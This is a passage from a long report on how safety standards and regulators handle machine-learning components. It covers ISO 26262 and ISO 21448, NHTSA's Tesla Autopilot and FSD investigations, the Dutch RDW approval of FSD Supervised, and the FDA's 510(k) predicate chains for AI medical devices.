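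The low grade for a miss therefore depends on an assumption about drivers that the feature itself can undermine. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) warns that drivers can become complacent because they think the system is smarter than it is, and can lose some of the skill they need to step in. The standard required makers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but the paper argues that this is too simple, because harm can occur without misuse or malfunction. It recommends broadening the definition of hazard to include the way people and cars affect each other.

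### Where ISO 26262 did not fit learned software

Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software development techniques listed in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, the level at which they assumed engineers would use machine learning. About 40 per cent of the 34 made no sense for a learned component. One of them forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, and a neural network has no variable names. Other techniques would work after some adaptation, and tests that look only at inputs and outputs apply unchanged. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower integrity levels. The classification rests on the judgement of three researchers, so the percentage is approximate.

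A deeper mismatch is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers have a complete specification to check each stage of the work against, and a training set cannot serve as one. Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, since people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. For the same reason, they did not want the standard to rule machine learning out. They suggested partial specifications instead. For example, if a specification states that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple check can reject some false detections.

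They doubted that more training data alone would bring the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels. Their remedies included using several recognisers trained on different data, treating disagreement between them as a sign of trouble, and restricting the learned component to a fixed set of safe actions. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because assessors then have no separate parts to examine.

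Carmakers could use similar methods to fit a learned component into the existing standard. Hand-written software around the camera can limit how hard and how long the car brakes, or delay braking until the radar also detects an obstacle. The strict requirements then apply mostly to the hand-written part. This works fairly well against false braking, but it doesn't help when the camera fails to detect a pedestrian.

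### The standards that followed

ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in January 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction. It treats failing to recognise a person with a large box as an insufficiency of the function, and the maker has to look for the conditions that cause it. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which can include relying on the system too much. The standard closed most of the gap that had let a missed detection count as limited performance.

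ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, was the first ISO document specifically about the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, the safety argument for the learned component, and monitoring after the car is on sale. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

The Volvo S60 with pedestrian braking went on sale in May 2010. ISO 21448 followed 12 years and one month later, and ISO/PAS 8800 after 14 years and seven months. The first cars with deep networks came in 2015, about nine years before ISO/PAS 8800. Some delay is normal, because standards usually record what an industry has already learned. Waiting also has advantages, since a detailed standard from 2010 would probably have prescribed methods for small classifiers that were out of date five years later. But until the standards were published, each company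 had to work out for itself how to argue convincingly that a learned component was safe.

Researchers at the University of York had published one answer in 2021. Their method is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and it builds the safety case for a learned component in six stages. For a pedestrian detector, these would look roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The engineers state what the car needs from the detector, and which hazards depend on it.
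2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into measurable targets, such as the share of pedestrians the detector must find at 40 metres, and say in what light and weather the targets apply.
3. **Data.** They show that the training and test images suit those requirements, for instance by including enough children, wheelchair users and people in the rain.
4. **Training.** They justify the type of model and explain how they developed it.
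5. **Verification.** They test the finished model on images that the developers have not used.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the detector still meets its requirements inside the real car, and plan for what happens when it errs.

Mobileye's 2004 results could have served as evidence for the fifth stage, but an AMLAS argument would also have to explain why five hours of daytime driving, mostly in two cities, are enough to predict performance on a wet evening in Detroit. The 2004 paper was a research report and wasn't presented as such an argument. Carmakers may well have written these arguments privately before selling cars. If they did, they should have returned to at least the fourth stage each time they switched to a new kind of model, even when the feature looked the same to the driver.

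### Do the braking rules require machine learning?

Automatic braking began as an option and is now legally required in Europe. The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) extended the emergency braking requirement to cover braking for pedestrians and cyclists, for new models from July 2024 and for all new cars from July 2026. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in 2024, with an original deadline of September 2029 for most makers. The standard requires light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and for pedestrians, and some of its pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

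Both rules set out what the car must do in tests with dummies at given speeds, without mentioning machine learning or prescribing a sensor. In principle, a carmaker could pass with a laser scanner and a hand-written rule to brake for anything of roughly human size. On real streets, however, that car would also brake for bins and bollards. The US standard includes tests for false braking, such as driving over a steel plate in the road, and a carmaker whose cars kept stopping for bins would soon face complaints and perhaps a recall.

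To brake for people and little else, a car has to tell people from other things, a task that Salay and colleagues thought might require learning from examples. Mobileye is planning on that basis. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), its product director for emergency braking expects cameras to meet the regulations without imaging radar or lidar, and recommends purpose-built chips for the AI models. So the rules probably require machine learning in practice, though not in law. Legislators decided that cars must brake for pedestrians, but they did not consider whether a learned component should recognise them.

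### Crashes avoided and pedestrians missed

The case for bringing in automatic braking step by step is strong. Mobileye's *Policy meets innovation* cites a study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and the US government pool their data. The study found 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic braking. Mobileye sells these systems and chose which figure to cite, but the figure comes from real drivers' crashes. A reduction that large would be very hard to explain if drivers' reliance on the system had cancelled out its benefit.

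The figure is limited evidence about learned components, because it covers cars running into other vehicles, which radar can also detect, and does not separate camera systems from the rest. It also reveals little about false braking, because when that causes a crash, another vehicle has usually hit the car with the feature.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and depends on lighting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2022 that automatic braking with pedestrian detection cut the risk of hitting a pedestrian by about a quarter. It found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. Volvo had listed darkness among the camera's limits in the manual for its 2010 system.

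## Tesla: from Autopilot to supervised self-driving

In 2015 Tesla's cars used a Mobileye camera chip to find lane markings and other vehicles, and software written by engineers kept the car in its lane. By 2024 one neural network was turning camera images into steering, braking and acceleration on city streets. Both products are legally driver assistance. On SAE International's scale of driving automation they are Level 2, which means the car can steer and control its speed, but a person must supervise it at all times.

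Because Level 2 depends on what the driver has to do, a learned component can take over the whole task of driving without changing the car's class, as long as somebody is still supposed to be watching. Tesla's product went through these steps:

| Date | Step | What the learned component did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot, with a Mobileye chip | Recognised lane markings and vehicles |
| October 2016 | New cars with eight cameras and Tesla's own networks | Much the same, but Tesla now trained it |
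| October 2020 | Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, for a small group of owners | Recognised junctions, traffic lights and road users in cities, while mostly hand-written code decided how to drive |
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar | Judged distance and speed from cameras alone |
| Early 2024 | FSD version 12 | Decided how to drive as well, from camera image to steering command |
| October 2025 | FSD version 14 | The same, and also parked the car on arrival |

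Version 12 was the largest change. According to Tesla's release notes, its new network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, which an assessor could in principle have read. The new system is end-to-end, a design that Salay and colleagues had advised carmakers against in 2017.

Tesla was open about its goal of full self-driving. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for it, and it gave the early city-streets software to a few owners before offering it to everyone. That looks more like a planned introduction than creep. But Tesla set the stages itself and needed no outside approval to move from one to the next.

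### What the United States asked before each release

At every step in the table, the US required Tesla to certify that its cars met the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard covers how a car should steer itself while a driver supervises. Tesla therefore did not have to show the regulator, NHTSA, any test results before it removed the radar or replaced the driving code with a neural network.

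Cars downloaded most of these changes over the air, much as phones download new software. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, notes that Tesla can send out updates in the United States without prior approval.

Tesla can update a feature even while NHTSA is investigating it. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) describes six updates that Tesla sent to cars under investigation for Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner. An update in February 2025 introduced a network that works out which parts of the space around the car are occupied, and one in November 2025 added object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA then closed the case but reserved the right to reopen it. Although the updates may well have made the feature safer, the investigators were examining a learned component that kept changing, and Tesla alone decided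 when each change was ready.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use. The agency can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to an engineering analysis, and press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. Tesla often carries out recalls through software updates. NHTSA can then open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

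### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The main Autopilot investigation began in 2021, after Teslas had run into emergency vehicles, and ended in April 2024. Autopilot in this case means two features working together, one that keeps the car in its lane and one that keeps its distance from the car ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. The other 467 fell into three groups:

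- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left it.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, typically by nudging the wheel, and the car drifted off the road.

The frontal crashes are the most informative about driver supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of them. In 59, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. In a related check of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of the drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

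These drivers had also passed the car's attention checks. Tesla's safety argument depended on a supervising driver, but its checks passed people who weren't supervising. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver checks with a system that did much of the driving. Other makers' systems stayed on when a driver adjusted the steering, whereas Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from helping to steer. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", since rivals used words like "assist".

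The investigators did not have reliable figures for crashes per mile, so they could not determine how often Autopilot failed. The case against it was based on the pattern in how it failed across the 467 crashes.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows the update installed on 2,007,492 of them, or almost 99 per cent. This is an advantage of over-the-air updates, since a recall that required owners to visit a garage would be unlikely to reach that rate.

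On the day NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It cited 20 crashes after the remedy and worrying results from its first tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released updates that seemed to address the same problems but were not part of the recall.

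The recall came more than eight years after Autopilot first steered a customer's car. Version 12 was already in use when NHTSA closed the investigation.

### The inquiries into FSD

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because of faults in FSD itself. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane, or enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping. Tesla fixed this with an update.

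Similar complaints came back after Tesla moved to a single network. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), that covers about 2.9 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involve cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes, and in some the car again went straight on from a turn-only lane. Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since dealt with the problem, but it's hard to know from outside whether the network now handles similar junctions better.

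NHTSA is asking in particular whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to supervise. In the Autopilot crashes, the driver typically had time to react but did not. If a car stopped at a red light suddenly drives off, even an attentive driver may react too late.

When Tesla dropped radar, it sent its cars software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust was obscuring the cameras' view and to warn the driver. Another NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the warning came just before impact or not at all. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an improved version of the software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March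 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that version or which cars had it.

That month the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* calls this the step that typically comes before a recall. In July the agency was still gathering evidence. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before or after it stopped using radar, and for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". A safety case for the change would have contained such tests. A European authority could have asked for them before the first car without radar went on sale, whereas NHTSA asked five years afterward.

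In June 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, described both FSD investigations as ongoing. Neither had led to a recall by then. NHTSA closed another investigation, into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, because it found little danger to drivers, though it did not rule out a defect.

Reports of individual crashes also need careful reading. In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly driving itself hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. By July, US accident investigators had established that the driver had overridden FSD, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes from NHTSA's filings. The public versions of these filings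 are partly blacked out, so outsiders can learn that a system was reportedly on but often not whether it caused the crash.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla responds that its cars crash less. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported that cars using Autopilot drove 6.36 million miles per crash, about nine times the US average of 702,000.

Much of the gap may come from how Tesla counts crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, and that only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment. If a company counted its own crashes by airbag deployments and everyone else's by police reports, a fleet of average safety would look 5.6 times safer than average. If that correction applied in full to Tesla's figure, the ninefold difference would shrink to about 1.6. The remaining advantage could easily disappear after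 accounting for road type and vehicle age, since drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car.

Since late 2025 Tesla has published separate figures for FSD, which put its rate of major collisions at about a seventh of the US average. Even if accurate, these figures describe the car and driver together. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, the miles still count in FSD's favour. This is a fair measure of a supervised system, but it gives little indication of how the same network would perform without supervision.

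A better test would compare Teslas using the system with similar Teslas that don't have it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, made such a comparison.

### How RDW approved FSD Supervised

In Europe, Tesla needed type approval first. It applied to RDW, and the process took more than 18 months. Tesla twice announced when it expected approval. After the first announcement, in November 2025, RDW replied that February 2026 was only when Tesla was due to demonstrate that the system met the requirements. RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026.

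It rests on two sets of rules. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays in control. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit existing rules.

*ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), explains why end-to-end networks may need the exemption. Regulation 171 sets specific limits on what a system may do, and engineers cannot always hold a large trained model to such limits. Traditional tests also assume that an assessor can repeat them and get the same result. Under Article 39, the maker must state why its technology conflicts with the rules, describe the safety implications, and present test results showing that the system is at least as safe as one that complies with the rules.

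This comes much closer to a decision point than anything in the American history of the product. RDW could have refused, and its officials knew they might be dealing with one large trained model. It is not entirely clear what they decided, because RDW's public explanations do not list the exemptions Tesla received. Ford also needed an exemption under Article 39, for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, so Tesla's exemptions may concern what the car does as much as the kind of program that does it.

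RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, carried out over 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW also compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that did not have FSD Supervised, and its own data experts checked Tesla's statistics.

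The driver remains responsible. RDW explained in April that sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the hands are free to take the wheel, though they need not be on it. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and eventually cannot switch the system on for a while. RDW also stressed that the European and American versions of the software differ and are not comparable. If so, neither the US investigations nor American mileage can show whether the European version is safe.

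Tesla must report safety-critical incidents to RDW. It must also report on the system's performance. The law requires these performance reports once a year, but RDW currently requires them every month. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands, without what RDW calls "relevant incidents".

That is encouraging but, like the Nimrod's long clean record, only limited evidence of safety. The United States has about one road death per 130 million kilometres, so a system no safer than average would probably also have covered those 24 million without one. The cars averaged only 600 kilometres each, and most of their drivers were still new to the system, so the complacency that Salay and colleagues warned about had little time to develop.

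### Questions from campaigners and from Reuters

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions in a letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asks for the evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires, and cites American insurance research that found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asks how the car detects a driver who is holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether RDW tested the system at night and in other countries, and whether RDW knew about the US investigations. The last question is how RDW assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system over weeks and months.

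The explanation RDW published in June addresses some of this by describing the test programme, the comparison with other Teslas and the monthly reports. It does not give the results of that comparison, and RDW says it can't always share details because makers supply commercially sensitive information. It also doesn't mention night driving, the US investigations or long-term reliance. In April RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

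In between, on 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had presented misleading safety data on FSD to European regulators (ETSC, 2026). The next day, the responsible minister defended RDW in the Dutch parliament, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). RDW replied that it had checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had not relied on them alone. The 1,000 test runs support RDW's claim that it had other evidence. But test runs are much better for finding out whether a car handles a given situation than for measuring rare crashes. To measure those, RDW needed data from a large number of kilometres, and it is hard to see who except Tesla could have supplied most of it.

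Other countries can accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, ETSC urged them to wait and asked who would investigate a crash, since Europe has no independent body like the American NTSB. At a meeting on 1 July, RDW said that if something happened in one of these countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there.

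### A new name, a smaller speed margin and a vote

Several governments objected that FSD Supervised let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the legal limit, which would be 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that on 6 October 2026 Germany's transport ministry said it would support approval across the EU with a speed margin of 10 per cent. Germany had also considered the name misleading, and Tesla had offered to call the product Tesla Assisted Driving. In the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

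RDW approved both changes on 3 November. The margin now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed features are off by default. RDW concluded that the changes would not make the system drive worse or have unexpected effects, and that the original approval still applied, so it did not amend the approval document. It also informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the approval by then. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026, in Chinese).

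In this case an outside authority applied the change test before the update went out. The case was easy, because a lower speed margin can hardly make the car more dangerous. A retrained network will be much harder to judge, since the car may drive better in most places and worse in a few that nobody thought to test. RDW's officials say that the duties after approval include assessing how software updates affect the Article 39 exemptions. They don't say how large an update has to be before the results of the 18 months of testing no longer apply to the car.

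Approval across the EU requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Germany and Italy have said they support it. Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against because of how the system handles speed limits. The Finnish transport agency had expected a vote in October. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, the vote may now take place on 15 December.

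### When there is no driver to rely on

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, for systems that drive without a person supervising them. It requires the maker to present a safety case. If a supervised car fails to see a cyclist, the driver is supposed to step in. Without a driver, the system has to deal with everything it meets. No list of tests could cover all of that, so the maker has to argue in the safety case why the tests it ran are enough.

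A supervised system still faces scrutiny under Regulation 171. The RDW officials describe an audit of how the company manages safety, a review of the system's safety concept, track tests, drives on public roads and monitoring after approval. But the maker may rely on the driver, and must therefore show that the car keeps the driver attentive, makes clear what it can't do, and hands back control in time. NHTSA faulted Autopilot on these points and is now questioning FSD on them.

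Neither UN regulation applies in the United States. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla certified them itself. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the day service began (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on deciding that some federal standards don't apply to such a car.

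## The US 510(k) route: AI devices cleared by comparison with older ones

American carmakers certify their own cars, but medical device companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device that carries more than a little risk. For AI devices, the FDA nearly always bases its decision on whether the new device is similar enough to an older one. This procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the US law on medical devices. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 went through 510(k). The FDA authorised fewer than two AI devices a year on average up to 2014, and 331 in 2025.

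### How the comparison works

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, as the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. Class I devices, such as bandages, only have to follow general rules, such as those on registration and good manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III is for risky devices that the FDA knows too little about to write such controls.

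A new device starts in Class III automatically, however harmless it is. The maker usually gets it out by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the new device joins the predicate's class and has to meet the same requirements. The maker must apply at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device, and must wait for the FDA's order before doing so.

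The comparison works roughly like this:

1. The maker chooses a predicate. The FDA may have cleared that device, in turn, by comparing it with something older.
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the comparison fails.
3. It then compares the technology. If the new device works differently, the FDA asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. If so, the comparison fails here too.
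4. If not, the maker has to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate, with test data where the FDA considers them necessary.

For machine learning, a lot depends on step 3. Suppose a company replaces a hand-written program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays with a neural network. The FDA could have asked "How many tumours does it miss?" about the old program too, so that question doesn't seem different. "Does it still work at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data?" does seem different, because the old program had no training data. But a reviewer could reword it as "Does it work for all patients?", which applies to both. The answer to step 3 therefore depends partly on how generally the reviewer phrases the question.

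### The two routes without a predicate

A maker without a suitable predicate has two other options. Premarket approval is the strictest route and is typical for Class III devices. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In a De Novo request, the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If it succeeds, the FDA creates a new category with its own special controls, and later devices can use the first one as a predicate.

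IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, is the clearest example of an explicit decision about a learned component. The software analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and reports whether the patient should be referred to an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, so the software isn't advisory in the usual sense. The company tested it on about 900 patients in ordinary primary care clinics. The FDA created a category for it that covers software with an "adaptive algorithm" that screens for eye disease, so the agency clearly knew what kind of program it was allowing to make this decision.

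*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined 168 AI devices from 2024. Only nine came through De Novo, and none through premarket approval. The median De Novo review took 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k), so a company that can find a plausible predicate saves about seven months and probably the cost of a trial.

### Where the chains begin

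A predicate can have its own predicate, so each device has a chain of predicates behind it. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had come from a predicate without AI, so in each of those chains a device with a learned component was cleared by comparison with one that had none.

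Some chains did contain an earlier AI device, but it was very old. The longest gaps went back to 2001 in radiology and haematology, and to 2008 in cardiology. A network from 2020 has little in common with a learned program from 2001, so even a predicate with AI may be of little help in deciding how to assess its successor. The learned component's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology, and the three researchers considered these changes a safety concern. Only a few recalls might have affected the AI components.

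The proportion had hardly changed by 2024. The 2025 study found that the devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 had 141 different predicates, and 50 of these, more than a third, were not AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates can grow by four or five devices in ten years.

### From breast lesions to heart disease

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the chains of 98 AI devices that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease, using the summaries that the FDA publishes after each clearance. One of these chains runs as follows:

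| Device | FDA number | What it is for | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | DEN170022 | Breast lesions | Nothing (De Novo) |
| Koios DS for Breast | K190442 | Breast lesions on ultrasound | QuantX |
| EchoGo Pro | K201555 | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound | Koios DS for Breast |

The FDA authorized QuantX through the De Novo route in 2017, in a category for software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious of cancer. Koios DS for Breast does much the same job. EchoGo Pro, like Koios DS, works with ultrasound, but it looks for narrowed heart arteries, which are not ordinarily considered lesions suspicious of cancer. The FDA made a decision at each step from QuantX to Koios DS to EchoGo Pro, but it never had to compare EchoGo Pro with QuantX.

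In the same way, OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures on X-rays, became the predicate for Transpara, which finds breast lesions on mammograms. Eight later breast devices used Transpara as their predicate.

People who study the FDA call this predicate creep, and it is older than the current wave of AI. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test from 2008 that works out where in the body a tumour started. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disease, and the predicate of that software was a screening test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

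A device can be safe even if its predicate is an odd match. The maker of EchoGo Pro may have given the FDA excellent data on hearts. If so, those data are the evidence for the device's safety, and the finding that it is equivalent to a breast device adds very little.

In the FDA's favour, the chains for all 98 devices go back to just four ancestors, and the FDA examined each of those without a predicate, three through De Novo and one through premarket approval. So the FDA did once decide that software could interpret images. The study left out another 200 radiology devices, which manage and process images without giving a diagnosis. Chains that start without AI are probably more common among these, because hospitals were using ordinary image-processing software long before neural networks.

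How far that first decision extends is disputed. Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch among the 67 devices for triage, which move urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue and all descend from a program that looks for signs of stroke. Harvey (2023), in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, objects that the FDA puts software for collapsed lungs and software for brain aneurysms under the same product code because both do triage, although missing one condition has very different consequences from missing the other. Harvey runs a consultancy in this field, but the objection seems logically right to me, because the risk depends on which patients end up at the back of the queue, and "triage" describes only what the software does to the queue.

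### When a software change needs a new submission

A maker that changes a cleared device must decide for itself whether the change needs a new 510(k). The federal rule requires one for a major change in intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises makers to base the decision on a list of new risks and changes to existing ones, including unintended effects. A change that could significantly improve safety or effectiveness also requires a new 510(k).

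If the maker concludes that an update doesn't need a new submission, it records its reasons and releases the update. An FDA inspector can ask to see the records, but nobody at the agency has to read them before the release. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that under the 2016 draft of this guidance, security patches would usually not need a submission, while a change that could create a hazardous situation or affect the device's clinical performance probably would.

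It can be hard to tell whether a retrained program needs a new 510(k). Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of the bleeds on brain scans, and its engineers retrain it to work with a new model of scanner, aiming for the same rate. They test it on 200 scans with bleeding and it finds 180, which is again 90 per cent. But with 200 scans, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 85 to 93 per cent, and at 85 per cent the program would miss 15 per cent of bleeds instead of 10. One careful company could therefore file a new 510(k), while another could record the change in a memo.

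The baseline for judging changes is stricter here than in many other tests. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) noted that under the draft guidance, makers should compare the changed device with the one in their most recent 510(k), not just with the previous version. Small changes therefore add up until they require a new submission. The linen cart would have needed one at its second change. After each new clearance, though, later changes are compared with the newly cleared version.

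### Approving future changes in advance

Since 2023 the FDA has also authorised predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that, under the FDA's August 2025 guidance, a plan doesn't allow a device to keep learning by itself or take on a new intended use, or allow the maker to swap in any model it likes.

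Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The engineers could not use the same patient's data for both training and testing, and they had to check that the update did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

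This is an almost pure case of planned gradual introduction, since the FDA sees the later steps before the maker takes the first. The weak point is that the maker itself checks whether an update has met the conditions.

So far, few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. The study of 2024 devices found plans in 16.7 per cent of the summaries reviewed. The studies covered different years and sets of devices, but in both, more than four in five devices had no plan.

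The St. Louis researchers call the low use of these plans a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One possible reason is that a plan is a promise to the regulator to run specific tests, while the ordinary change test lets the company decide case by case. Companies may also not know at clearance what they will want to change in two years.

### What makers show about performance

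A 510(k) submission mainly argues that the device is as safe as its predicate, and the FDA decides how much testing is needed to support that argument. The submission doesn't normally contain a safety case.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices and stated that the maker had done no such study for 218. The other 180 didn't say. About half of the 505 summaries left out the study's design. Among the rest, 193 studies were retrospective, meaning the maker ran the software on old data, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials.

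Retrospective tests are reasonable for some of this software. A few hundred stored scans with expert measurements may be enough to test a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber. Such tests are much weaker evidence for a program that influences what doctors do, because stored scans can't show whether doctors will start to trust the program too much. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, from August 2026, gives its main finding in its title.

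The summaries also leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the learned component. Youssef and colleagues looked for the instructions experts followed when labelling the training images and found them for none of the 98 devices. For 56 devices, the summary didn't explain how the maker had established the correct answers. If a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies put it, the public record of these clearances contains almost no specifications. The FDA may well have seen information that it did not publish.

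### The FDA's list of AI devices and what it misses

Nearly all of these studies start from the FDA's online list of AI devices. The agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries of devices it has authorised and in the official names of their categories. Whether a device appears on the list therefore depends a good deal on how its maker described it.

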